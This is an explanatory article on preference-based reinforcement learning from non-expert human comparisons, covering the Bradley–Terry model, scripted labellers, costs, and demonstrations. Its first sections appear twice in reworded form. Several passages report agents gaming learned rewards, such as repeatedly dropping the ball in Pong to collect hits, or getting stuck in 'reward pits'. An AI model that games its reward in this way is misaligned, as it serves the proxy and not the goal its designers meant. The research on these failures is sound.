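# Non-expert human feedback in preference-based reinforcement learning: its quality, its limits and what expertise adds

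## How an agent learns from human comparisons, and who counts as an expert

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The return is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

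Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg but would struggle to define one as a formula over a robot's sensor readings, and an agent that trains on a rough formula often finds a way to score well without doing the job. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare short pieces of the agent's behaviour, a neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the agent uses the network's output as its reward. Many authors call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses that term more widely, to include ratings, corrections and advice in plain language.

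The people who make the comparisons, called raters, are often hired workers given a sentence or two of instruction. How much that matters depends on how the procedure uses their answers and on what one thinks an expert would do differently.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version of learning from human comparisons that most later work builds on. The agent plays an Atari game or controls a simulated robot, and the program cuts the recordings into segments of one to two seconds, which is 25 time steps in the Atari games and 15 to 60 in the robot tasks.

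The program then chooses which pairs of segments to show. It keeps three copies of the reward model, each fitted to a different random resampling of the labels, and uses all three to predict the winner of about ten times more pairs than raters will see. It sends raters the pairs on which the copies disagree most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

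The rater watches the two clips and answers left, right, "tie" or "can't tell", typically in three to five seconds. The program records a tie as half a vote for each clip and drops the pair if the answer is "can't tell". It refits the reward model to the labels collected so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the model's output as if that were the real reward. The updated policy's behaviour supplies new clips to compare. All of these steps run in parallel, so training never pauses for a rater.

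People have to keep providing new labels during training because the agent keeps reaching situations that the old labels don't cover. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

A common variant saves money by dropping the loop between training and labelling. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers label segments from fixed archives of behaviour. They then fitted a reward model to the labels, used it to score each whole archive, and trained a policy on the scored data with no further interaction. Other researchers can reuse such labels, but raters can only judge behaviour that the archive contains.

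### From choices to a reward

A rater says only which segment is better, and the reward model has to output numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the rewards in segment $\sigma$. The chance that a rater prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\beta R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\beta R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

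The rationality coefficient, β, measures how closely a rater's choices follow the difference in reward. At zero the rater is guessing, and as β grows the rater comes closer to always picking the better segment. Christiano and colleagues in effect set β to 1.

To fit the reward model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss over the database of comparisons,

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

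where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the rater chose segment 1, 0 and 1 if the rater chose segment 2, and one half each for a tie. A confident prediction that turns out wrong costs a lot. Suppose the summed rewards are 4 and 3:

| β | Chance of choosing the better segment | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater chooses the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
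| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

A rater with β = 0.2 does barely better than chance on a pair that a rater with β = 5 almost never gets wrong.

Some inconsistency is useful because it helps the model estimate how far apart two segments are in reward. If 73 out of 100 answers favour segment 1, the loss at β = 1 is lowest when the model puts the two segments one unit of reward apart. If all 100 favour it, the model learns that segment 1 is better, but not by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues note in their survey that a noisy rater can sometimes supply more information than a perfectly reliable one.

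They also note that β is hard to measure because only its product with the reward difference enters the formula, so doubling every reward and halving β predicts the same choices. Without some comparisons whose true rewards are known, we can't tell from the data whether a rater is careless or the segments have nearly equal rewards.

The formula also fails to account for people pressing the wrong key on easy pairs, because its error rate approaches zero as the gap between segments grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are uniformly random, which leaves a 5% error rate on even the most obvious comparison. Later work usually uses a separate mistake rate, ε, which is the probability that a label is flipped regardless of the pair.

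### Scripted labellers and the grading problem

Human raters are slow and cost money, and their true reward function is unknown, so there is nothing to check their labels against. Most experiments replace them with a scripted labeller, a program that reads the benchmark reward (the hand-written reward or game score, which the agent never sees) and marks whichever segment has more of it as preferred.

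In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the scripted labeller less perfect. Their labeller can have a finite β or a mistake rate of 10%, skip pairs in which neither segment is good, declare ties, or give more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. *B-Pref* remains the standard tool. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) used the same kinds of noise to alter 16% or 28% of its scripted labels. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used only flawless scripted labels.

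To grade the result, Lee and colleagues take the normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on preferences}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the benchmark reward}}$$

A value of 1 means learning from comparisons did not reduce performance. On the Atari game Qbert, Yuan and colleagues' scores give values of 0.74 for scripted labels and 1.03 for crowd labels.

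The benchmark reward is used both to generate the scripted labels and to score the results, so a scripted label is correct by definition. A human label that disagrees with the benchmark counts as an error, whether the rater made a mistake, couldn't see something relevant, or had a sensible preference that the benchmark leaves out. The standard robot tasks, for example, subtract reward for large torques (the turning forces at the joints). Torque isn't visible in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed that term before their experiments. If they had kept it, their raters would have been marked down for missing something they couldn't see.

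Many papers nevertheless treat disagreement with the benchmark as human error. *MENTOR* (2024) found that human and scripted labels differed in 10% to 20% of cases and attributed this to human mistakes. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% and 55% of human labels contradicted the benchmark reward in two datasets where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, and calls the labels exceptionally noisy.

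I don't think noise can be the whole story there, since pure guessing would contradict the benchmark only half the time.

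## How an agent learns from human comparisons, and who counts as an expert

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The return is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards counting for less. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

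Reinforcement learning usually needs a reward function, a formula that scores the agent's behaviour, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg but would struggle to define one as a formula over a robot's sensor readings, and an agent that trains on a rough formula often finds a way to score well without doing the job. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people instead compare short pieces of the agent's behaviour, a neural network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the network's output. Many authors call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses that term more broadly to include ratings, corrections and advice in plain language.

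The people who make the comparisons, called raters, are often hired workers given a sentence or two of instruction. How much this matters depends on how the procedure uses their answers and what an expert would do differently.

### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of preference-based reinforcement learning that most later work builds on. The agent plays an Atari game or controls a simulated robot, and the program cuts recordings of its behavior into segments of one to two seconds. A segment lasted 25 time steps in the Atari games and 15 to 60 in the robot tasks.

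The program then chooses which pairs of segments to show raters. It fits three copies of the reward model, each to a different random resampling of the labels, and uses all three to predict the winner of about ten times as many pairs as raters will see. Raters get the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

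The rater watches the two clips and answers left, right, "tie" or "can't tell", typically in three to five seconds. The program records a tie as half a vote for each clip and drops the pair if the answer is "can't tell". The program then refits the reward model to the labels collected so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy using the model's output as the reward. The updated policy's behaviour supplies new clips to compare. These steps run in parallel, so training doesn't pause for the rater's answers.

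The agent needs new comparisons throughout training because it keeps reaching situations that the earlier ones didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally over and over.

A common variant saves money by using a fixed archive of behaviour instead of repeatedly collecting new behaviour and labels during training. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers label segments from such archives, fitted a reward model to the labels, used it to score each archive in full, and trained a policy on the scored data with no further interaction. Other researchers can reuse the labels, but raters can't judge behaviour that the archive doesn't contain.

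### From choices to a reward

A rater says only which segment is better, and the reward model has to output numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the rewards in segment $\sigma$. The chance that a rater prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\beta R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\beta R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

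The rationality coefficient, β, measures how closely a rater's choices follow the difference in reward. At zero the rater is guessing, and as β grows the rater comes closer to picking the better segment every time. Christiano and colleagues in effect set β to 1.

To fit the reward model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss over the database of comparisons,

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

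where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the rater chose segment 1, 0 and 1 if the rater chose segment 2, and one half each for a tie. A confident prediction that turns out wrong costs a lot. Suppose the summed rewards are 4 and 3:

| β | Chance of choosing the better segment | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater chooses the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
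| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

A rater with β = 0.2 does barely better than chance on a pair that a rater with β = 5 almost never gets wrong.

Some inconsistency is useful. If 73 out of 100 answers favour segment 1, the loss at β = 1 is lowest when the model puts the two segments about one unit of reward apart. If all 100 favour it, the model learns the order but very little about the distance. Kaufmann and colleagues note in their survey that a noisy rater can sometimes supply more information than a perfectly reliable one.

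They also describe a problem with measuring β. Only the product of β and the reward difference enters the formula, so doubling every reward and halving β predicts the same choices. Without some comparisons whose true rewards are already known, a researcher can't tell from the data whether a rater is careless or the segments are nearly equal in reward.

Under the formula, errors also vanish as the gap between segments grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are uniformly random, which leaves a 5% error rate on even the most obvious comparison. Later work often uses a separate mistake rate, ε, the probability that a label is flipped, regardless of the pair.

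### Scripted labellers and the grading problem

Human raters are slow and cost money, and their true reward function is unknown, so their labels can't be checked against it. Many experiments replace them with a scripted labeller, a program that reads the benchmark reward (the hand-written reward or game score, which the agent never sees) and picks whichever segment has more of it.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made the scripted labeller less perfect. It can have a finite β or a 10% mistake rate, skip pairs in which neither segment is good, declare ties, or weight the end of a clip more than its beginning. Scripted labels are still widely used. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alters 16% or 28% of its scripted labels with the same kinds of noise, and the main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*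 (2026) use error-free ones.

To grade the result, Lee and colleagues take the normalised return:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on preferences}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the benchmark reward}}$$

A value of 1 means that learning from comparisons did not lower the agent's score. The scores Yuan and colleagues report for the Atari game Qbert give values of 0.74 for scripted labels and 1.03 for crowd labels.

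The problem is that the benchmark reward is both the source of the scripted labels and the standard for judging results. Before any noise is added, scripted labels are correct by definition. A human label that disagrees with the benchmark counts as an error, whether the rater slipped, couldn't see something, or had a sensible preference that the benchmark's designer left out. The standard robot tasks, for example, subtract reward for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that term because nobody can see torque directly in a video clip. Keeping it would have counted against their raters' labels.

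Researchers still often treat disagreement with the benchmark as human error. *MENTOR* (2024) found that human and scripted labels differed in 10% to 20% of cases and attributed the differences to human mistakes. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% and 55% of the human labels contradicted the benchmark reward in two datasets where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, and describes these labels as exceptionally noisy.

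Unless the samples are tiny, labels that contradict the benchmark 60% of the time probably reflect a consistent tendency as well as noise, since pure guessing would contradict it only half the time. Yuan and colleagues collected crowd labels for the same two tasks (possibly not the same labels). With their simpler reward model, the crowd-trained agents beat the script-trained ones on the benchmark's own score, 57 to 50 and 63 to 60. With a larger model, the two kinds of agent scored about the same.

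Scripted labels have an advantage because they are computed from the same score used to grade the agent, but agents trained on them don't always outperform agents trained on human labels. One reason is that the benchmark score covers a whole run, while each label covers only a second or two of play. If neither clip contains a point scored, the scripted labeller records a tie, whereas a person can see that one player is about to score.

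A small gap in favour of scripted labels is hard to interpret. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones over seven datasets. The difference could come from human error, or from holding raters to a standard that nobody gave them. Asking people to judge the finished agents would help to separate these explanations. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in addition to reporting the usual success rates. Three annotators compared matched runs without knowing which agent had produced each one. Three is very few, but their judgements are independent of the scripted reward.

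### Who counts as an expert

The literature uses "expert" for at least three different things.

In everyday speech, an expert is a person skilled in the task, such as a strong Qbert player or a surgeon who judges a surgical robot. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) defines expertise mathematically as the ability to assess behaviour reliably according to one's own underlying preferences. In its model, the reliability parameter β varies between raters and situations, so the same person can judge one kind of segment reliably and be close to guessing on another.

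Yuan and colleagues use "experts" to mean themselves, the people who know what the task is supposed to be. Their roughly 100 crowd workers had no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. In a test on a simulated left turn in traffic, the authors labelled 300 segments, and five workers then labelled 100 each under three conditions. In the first, workers saw only the task description. In the second, they also saw five examples with the authors' analysis. In the third, the team also filtered out labels that agreed poorly with a small set of the authors' own. Agreement with the authors rose at each stage and ended at 98%. This shows that the authors communicated what they wanted well, but the test did not measure whether they are better judges of driving than the workers.

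The same paper also says that scripted labels, which a few lines of code produce, "can be considered as expert labels". *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) calls practically every rater an expert, yet praises the method for opening the field to non-expert users. The claim that non-experts did nearly as well as experts therefore means different things depending on who or what counted as an expert in the comparison. In the founding experiments, contractors supplied most of the labels, but an author labelled two of the robot tasks, and the authors' own labels trained the well-known backflip.

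Skill is also different from access to information. Kaufmann and colleagues recount a case in which an agent learned behaviour that looked right only from the raters' camera angle. A second camera might have let a novice notice a problem that a professional roboticist with only the first could easily have missed. Instructions make the distinction less clear. Christiano and colleagues asked their Atari raters to play each game for five minutes before rating it, which builds a little skill. They told raters on the robot tasks which joint to watch and how to break ties, which gave them the designers' intentions directly.

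### Agreement between raters

Where no benchmark reward exists, researchers fall back on asking whether raters agree with one another. Raw percentages mislead, because two people who flip coins agree on half of all pairs. Fleiss' κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $A$ is the average share of rater pairs that give the same answer, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the share expected if everyone answered at random with the same overall frequencies. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

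Correcting for chance agreement can considerably change how agreement rates compare. Kaufmann and colleagues collect such rates from language-model projects. Researchers in one team agreed with each other 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, and researchers in another agreed 73% of the time. If the second team was choosing between two texts, and if raters used all the answers equally often, the corrected values are nearly the same, at about 0.47 and 0.46.

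κ measures how much raters agree, which is different from how accurate they are. It will be high if the same camera angle misleads all the raters in the same way, and low if careful raters compare segments that are nearly identical.

### Three ways a label can fail

The simplest rater error is a slip, such as looking away or hitting the wrong key. Slips are independent of one another, so they average out over many labels. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves a related result for raters whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β. As the number of random comparisons grows without limit, the estimated reward converges on the true one for any positive, finite β. The labels are uninformative only when β = 0. In practice, the number of comparisons is limited because every label costs money.

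Some pairs are too close to tell apart reliably. With a reward gap of 0.1, a rater with β = 1 picks the better segment 52.5% of the time, and a rater with β = 5 picks it 62% of the time. Such low accuracy doesn't mean the rater is careless. More labels still help, but each one adds very little information, and the program's choice of questions can make this worse. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that one popular rule, which picks the pairs whose answers the reward model predicts with the least confidence, in effect selects those that are hardest for a person to answer.

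Raters can also make the same errors. They may give too much weight to the end of a clip, which Lee and colleagues' short-sighted labeller imitates by giving the first of 25 steps about 8% of the weight of the last. If all raters share a bias, extra labels make the wrong answer look more certain. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring the worse segment, a majority vote of 11 raters picks it 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 picks it about 98% of the time.

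## What non-expert raters achieved in the first Atari and robot experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Most of the raters were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. After a sentence or two of instruction, they compared 700 pairs of clips for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. For comparison, the team trained some agents on scripted labels and others by ordinary reinforcement learning on the benchmark reward.

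The raters supervised very little of an Atari run. Their 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips covered at most 275,000 of its 50 million time steps, or about 0.5%.

### Results on the simulated robots

With 700 scripted labels, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than agents trained on the benchmark reward, even though scripted labels contain no information except that reward. Christiano and colleagues guess that the reward model assigns reward to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward, so the agent gets a useful signal sooner. Researchers call this reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it.

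Human labels were usually a little less effective than scripted ones. Depending on the task, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient. At half the efficiency, 700 human labels were as useful as about 350 scripted ones.

The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run to the right, where human labels clearly beat scripted ones. Contractors had instructions to prefer whichever robot was standing upright, and to compare speeds only if both or neither were upright. The benchmark reward also has a bonus for staying upright, but it is a simple hand-written term and helped less. Whoever wrote the instructions therefore deserves at least as much credit for the result as the contractors, who applied a good rule but didn't have to come up with it.

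The evidence is weaker than the paper's graphs suggest. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average five. Reinforcement learning scores can vary considerably between runs with identical settings, so a small gap between one human run and an average of scripted ones could easily be due to chance. Contractors labelled only six of the eight tasks, and an author labelled the other two, Reacher and Cheetah. On Hopper, one of the six, progress was irregular because a contractor strayed from the labelling schedule.

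### Results on Atari

The Atari games were harder, even with perfect labels. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 scripted labels matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Qbert, they slowly approached its performance. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a great deal but never matched it.

On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and they often matched a set of scripted labels that was 40% smaller. In other words, 5,500 human labels were often worth about 3,300 scripted ones. (The paper's Atari section gives the scripted label counts as 350, 700 and 1,400, which looks like a slip carried over from the robot section.)

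Christiano and colleagues suggest three causes for the shortfall: labelling errors, different standards among contractors on the same run, and uneven labelling rates, so that too many labels came from one stage of the agent's progress. They didn't test which mattered most. Better scheduling could fix the uneven rates, which are unrelated to how well contractors judge clips.

Human raters had their clearest success in Enduro, a racing game. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it had almost nothing to learn from under ordinary reinforcement learning or with scripted labels. Human raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their labels got a higher game score than A3C, the ordinary reinforcement learning method in the experiment, and did about as well as DQN, another method that handles this game better. The contractors who did the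 rating needed no expertise, because anyone can see that a car is gaining on the traffic, even before it scores.

On Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think that short clips of the game may be confusing to watch. Non-experts can probably judge the game, though, since Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels later worked slightly better than the benchmark reward. In a 2018 follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, contractors also did about as well as the script on Qbert, this time with an agent that had begun by imitating a good player. Their labels did not capture small differences within a clip, such as whether the agent had coloured one cube or two, but the learned reward still followed the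 game score well over 1,000 steps. The 2017 failure may be largely due to a single bad run.

The authors did the labelling for the backflip and the paper's other new behaviours themselves, so these results aren't evidence about non-experts. The backflip took 900 comparisons, a Cheetah robot that runs on one leg took 800, and an Enduro car that keeps level with the traffic instead of overtaking it took about 1,300. The results show how much someone who knows exactly what they want can convey in about an hour.

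### What "diminishing returns" meant

Near the end of the paper, Christiano and colleagues write that they are "already hitting diminishing returns on further sample-complexity improvements", where sample complexity is the number of labels an agent needs. They mean that the financial benefit of needing fewer labels was shrinking, because labels had become so cheap that computing cost about as much. They do not mean that more labels, or better ones, had stopped helping.

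A footnote gives the costs of one Atari run. Renting a machine with one graphics processor for a day cost about $25, and collecting 5,000 labels took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. A person who watched all 50 million steps at normal speed would need over 900 hours, which would cost about $6,700 at the same wage. The method had therefore already made nearly all of the possible saving, and removing the labels altogether would save only another $36.

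This calculation leaves out label quality. Extra labels were also still improving the agents in the paper's own results. On the robots, 1,400 scripted labels beat 700, and on Breakout the score rose from 20 to 50 with enough of them. A later crowd study of walking robots found that performance gains leveled off, but for reasons unrelated to the price of computing.

Human preferences cost far more for language models today than they did in the 2017 Atari and robot experiments. Christiano and colleagues' figures work out at about 0.7 cents per comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts one human preference at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and a preference from an AI model at under one cent. Comparing two long answers takes more time and often more knowledge than comparing two clips of Pong.

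It is less clear how the cost of labour now compares with that of computing. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing for leading language models in 2024. This probably overstates the ratio, because their labour figure is the revenue of the big labelling companies, whatever customers did with the data, while their computing figure covers only each model's final training run and not the experiments before it.

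Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report prices from interviews with people who build or buy training tasks for language models. These tasks are now a major use of paid human work in reinforcement learning, though they usually come with an automatic grader and so aren't preference labels. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and the computing to train on it costs an estimated $2,400. In total, AI companies still spend far more on computing than on tasks.

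Whether using fewer labels saves money depends on these prices. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) presents a method for choosing which steps in a fixed archive should get a reward label. It selects steps where the reward model is uncertain and from which the agent can reach valuable situations. On one maze task, it needed about a thirtieth of the labels but about 20 times the computation. The table applies these ratios to Christiano and colleagues' Atari run and to SkyRL-SQL, a language model for database queries. Zhu and Kang price SkyRL-SQL's 600 training examples at $100 each.

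| | Computing | Labels | Total | Total after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari run, 2017 | $25 | $36 | $61 | $501 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | $60,000 | $60,360 | $9,200 |

Nobody has shown that the maze result carries over to either case, so this is only arithmetic. But it shows why a saving that was not worthwhile for minimum-wage clip comparisons can be worth a lot when each label costs $100.

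### Adding demonstrations from a skilled player

Ibarz and colleagues' follow-up used nine Atari games, six of them from the first study. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most runs used scripted labels. Contractors with no reinforcement learning experience labelled one set of runs on the 6,800-label schedule and another on the 3,400-label schedule. They had the same instruction to judge only what they could see in the clips.

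The main addition was demonstrations by a professional game tester, who recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, then trained on the reward model as before. The recordings stayed in its training data throughout.

There were two reasons to add demonstrations to the comparisons. First, comparisons carry little information, because a choice between two clips gives at most one bit and the contractors made about 750 choices an hour. Second, raters can't reward something the agent never does. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to make a long sequence of correct moves before scoring, so clips from an untrained agent show no progress and choosing between them helps little. A demonstration takes the agent to the interesting parts of the game, and raters can start from there.

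Adding demonstrations to preference labels typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, even counting the time spent recording them. The full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours at 750 labels an hour, while the recordings ranged from about 12 minutes of play (Breakout) to 84 minutes (Qbert). A fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. On Qbert, 1,133 labels with demonstrations beat 6,800 without them. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents made no progress from preference labels alone.

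The benefit of demonstrations depended on the game and on the tester's skill at it. In Pong the tester lost by eight points on average, but the agents learned to win by about 19, because comparisons allow an agent to become better than the person it first copied. In Enduro, where the tester was relatively weak, demonstrations made the agents worse.

A similar problem occurred in Breakout, where the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce around behind it. The tester didn't do this. In some runs the team created extra labels automatically by marking the tester's clips as better than the beginner agent's. These labels took no human time and helped in the three games where exploration is hardest (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), but they lowered scores in Breakout.

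When training included demonstrations, contractors did about as well as the script in most games. They did better in Beamrider, probably because they rewarded useful steps that led up to a score. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

### Why human labels did worse in three games

With scripted or human labels, an agent can score badly because the reward model fails to fit the labels or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. With human labels, it can also score badly because raters make mistakes or because they may want something other than a high score. Ibarz and colleagues tried to separate these last two causes.

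To measure the effect of mistakes, the researchers added errors to scripted labels at various rates and trained agents on those labels. The contractors had an error rate between 5% and 10%, which made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Later work with simulated flawed raters covers many more tasks and kinds of error.

Montezuma's Revenge is probably so sensitive to rater mistakes because most pairs of clips contain no points, so the correct label is a tie. Suppose 95% of 6,800 pairs are ties, which leaves 340 with a real difference. A rater who wrongly picks a winner in 5% of the ties adds 323 meaningless preferences, nearly as many as the real ones. In a game where something happens in every clip, the same mistake rate would leave the large majority of labels useful.

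In Breakout and Pong, the contractors gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. Mistakes can't explain the results in these two games, because the added noise did little harm there. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive because staying still helped it avoid dying.

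The instructions, and not just inexperience, may be partly responsible for this. Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed contractors as in the 2017 study. That study's guide to Breakout starts with hitting the ball with the paddle, then covers breaking blocks. In its general advice on Atari, a clip in which the agent dies is "definitely bad". If the contractors had the same sheet, some of them were following its instructions. A skilled player with the same instructions might have produced similar labels.

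The paper also doesn't split the 5% to 10% figure into slips and deliberate departures from the game score. If it counts contractors as mistaken when they preferred hitting the ball over scoring a point, the true rate of slips was lower and the noise test is harder to interpret.

### When shaping helps and when it traps the agent

When human raters shaped the reward, the agent learned to overtake in Enduro but to drop the ball in Pong. Ibarz and colleagues had expected shaping to be most useful in games that need a lot of exploration, and the labels show that contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But these preferences created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour because the reward model kept rewarding it.

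Theory gives a fairly simple account of the difference. Suppose every situation $s$ in a game has a number $\phi(s)$ that says how promising it is. A bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is safe if it equals the change in that number,

$$\text{bonus} = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Bonus rewards don't change which behaviour is best if each bonus equals the change in a score assigned to the agent's state (with a small correction if later rewards count for less). When an agent returns to the state it started from, its bonuses cancel, so they give it no reason to keep circling. In Enduro, a rater who prefers gaining on a car to standing still, and standing still to falling behind, gives a bonus of roughly this kind. In Pong, however, a rater who rewards hitting the ball subtracts nothing when the ball returns, so the agent can collect the same reward indefinitely.

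Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, use this idea to explain why human comparisons work as well as they do. The standard model assumes that raters add up the reward inside each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people usually judge how good the decisions were, including the position in which the clip ends. Their alternative measure is regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

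$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from situation $s$. Take two Enduro clips with no overtaking, both from a position where a perfect driver could still earn 5 points. In one the car keeps its prospects intact and ends at 5, so the regret is zero. In the other it crashes and ends at 3, so the regret is 2. A scripted labeller declares a tie, since neither clip contains a point. A rater who goes by regret picks the first.

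*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, an earlier paper from 2022, gives a similar example with a car and a brick wall. In one clip, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip shows no loss of reward, yet most people would probably prefer the second. According to Knox and colleagues, the 2022 study found that regret fits real human choices better than summed reward does.

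If raters do judge by regret, the reward model learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, which is not what its designers intended. The best action gets zero and the rest get negative numbers. This is an extreme form of helpful shaping, because the agent no longer has to look ahead to tell whether an action was good. In Knox and colleagues' tests on 100 small artificial worlds, agents learned faster from such a reward than from the true one, even when it contained estimation errors.

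The errors become dangerous when they give a positive total reward to a loop, a sequence of steps that returns to where it started. In a task that should end, the agent then earns the most reward by never finishing. Comparisons alone can't rule this out, because adding the same positive constant to the reward for every step raises both clips in a pair equally. The predicted choices stay the same while the loop's total reward rises. In 1,080 runs on 90 small worlds, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with taking the action it rated highest. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of them, the sign of the total reward for the highest-reward loop predicted which would do better.

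The Atari agents in Ibarz and colleagues' study effectively played one endless episode, so adding a constant to the reward at every step would not have changed their best strategy. They could still get stuck in any cycle that gave more reward per step than real progress did, and the dropped ball in Pong seems to be an example.

Knox and colleagues used simulated preferences in these tests, so the results don't show that regret explains the contractors' labels. The theory also doesn't predict in which game a given group of raters will shape the reward badly.

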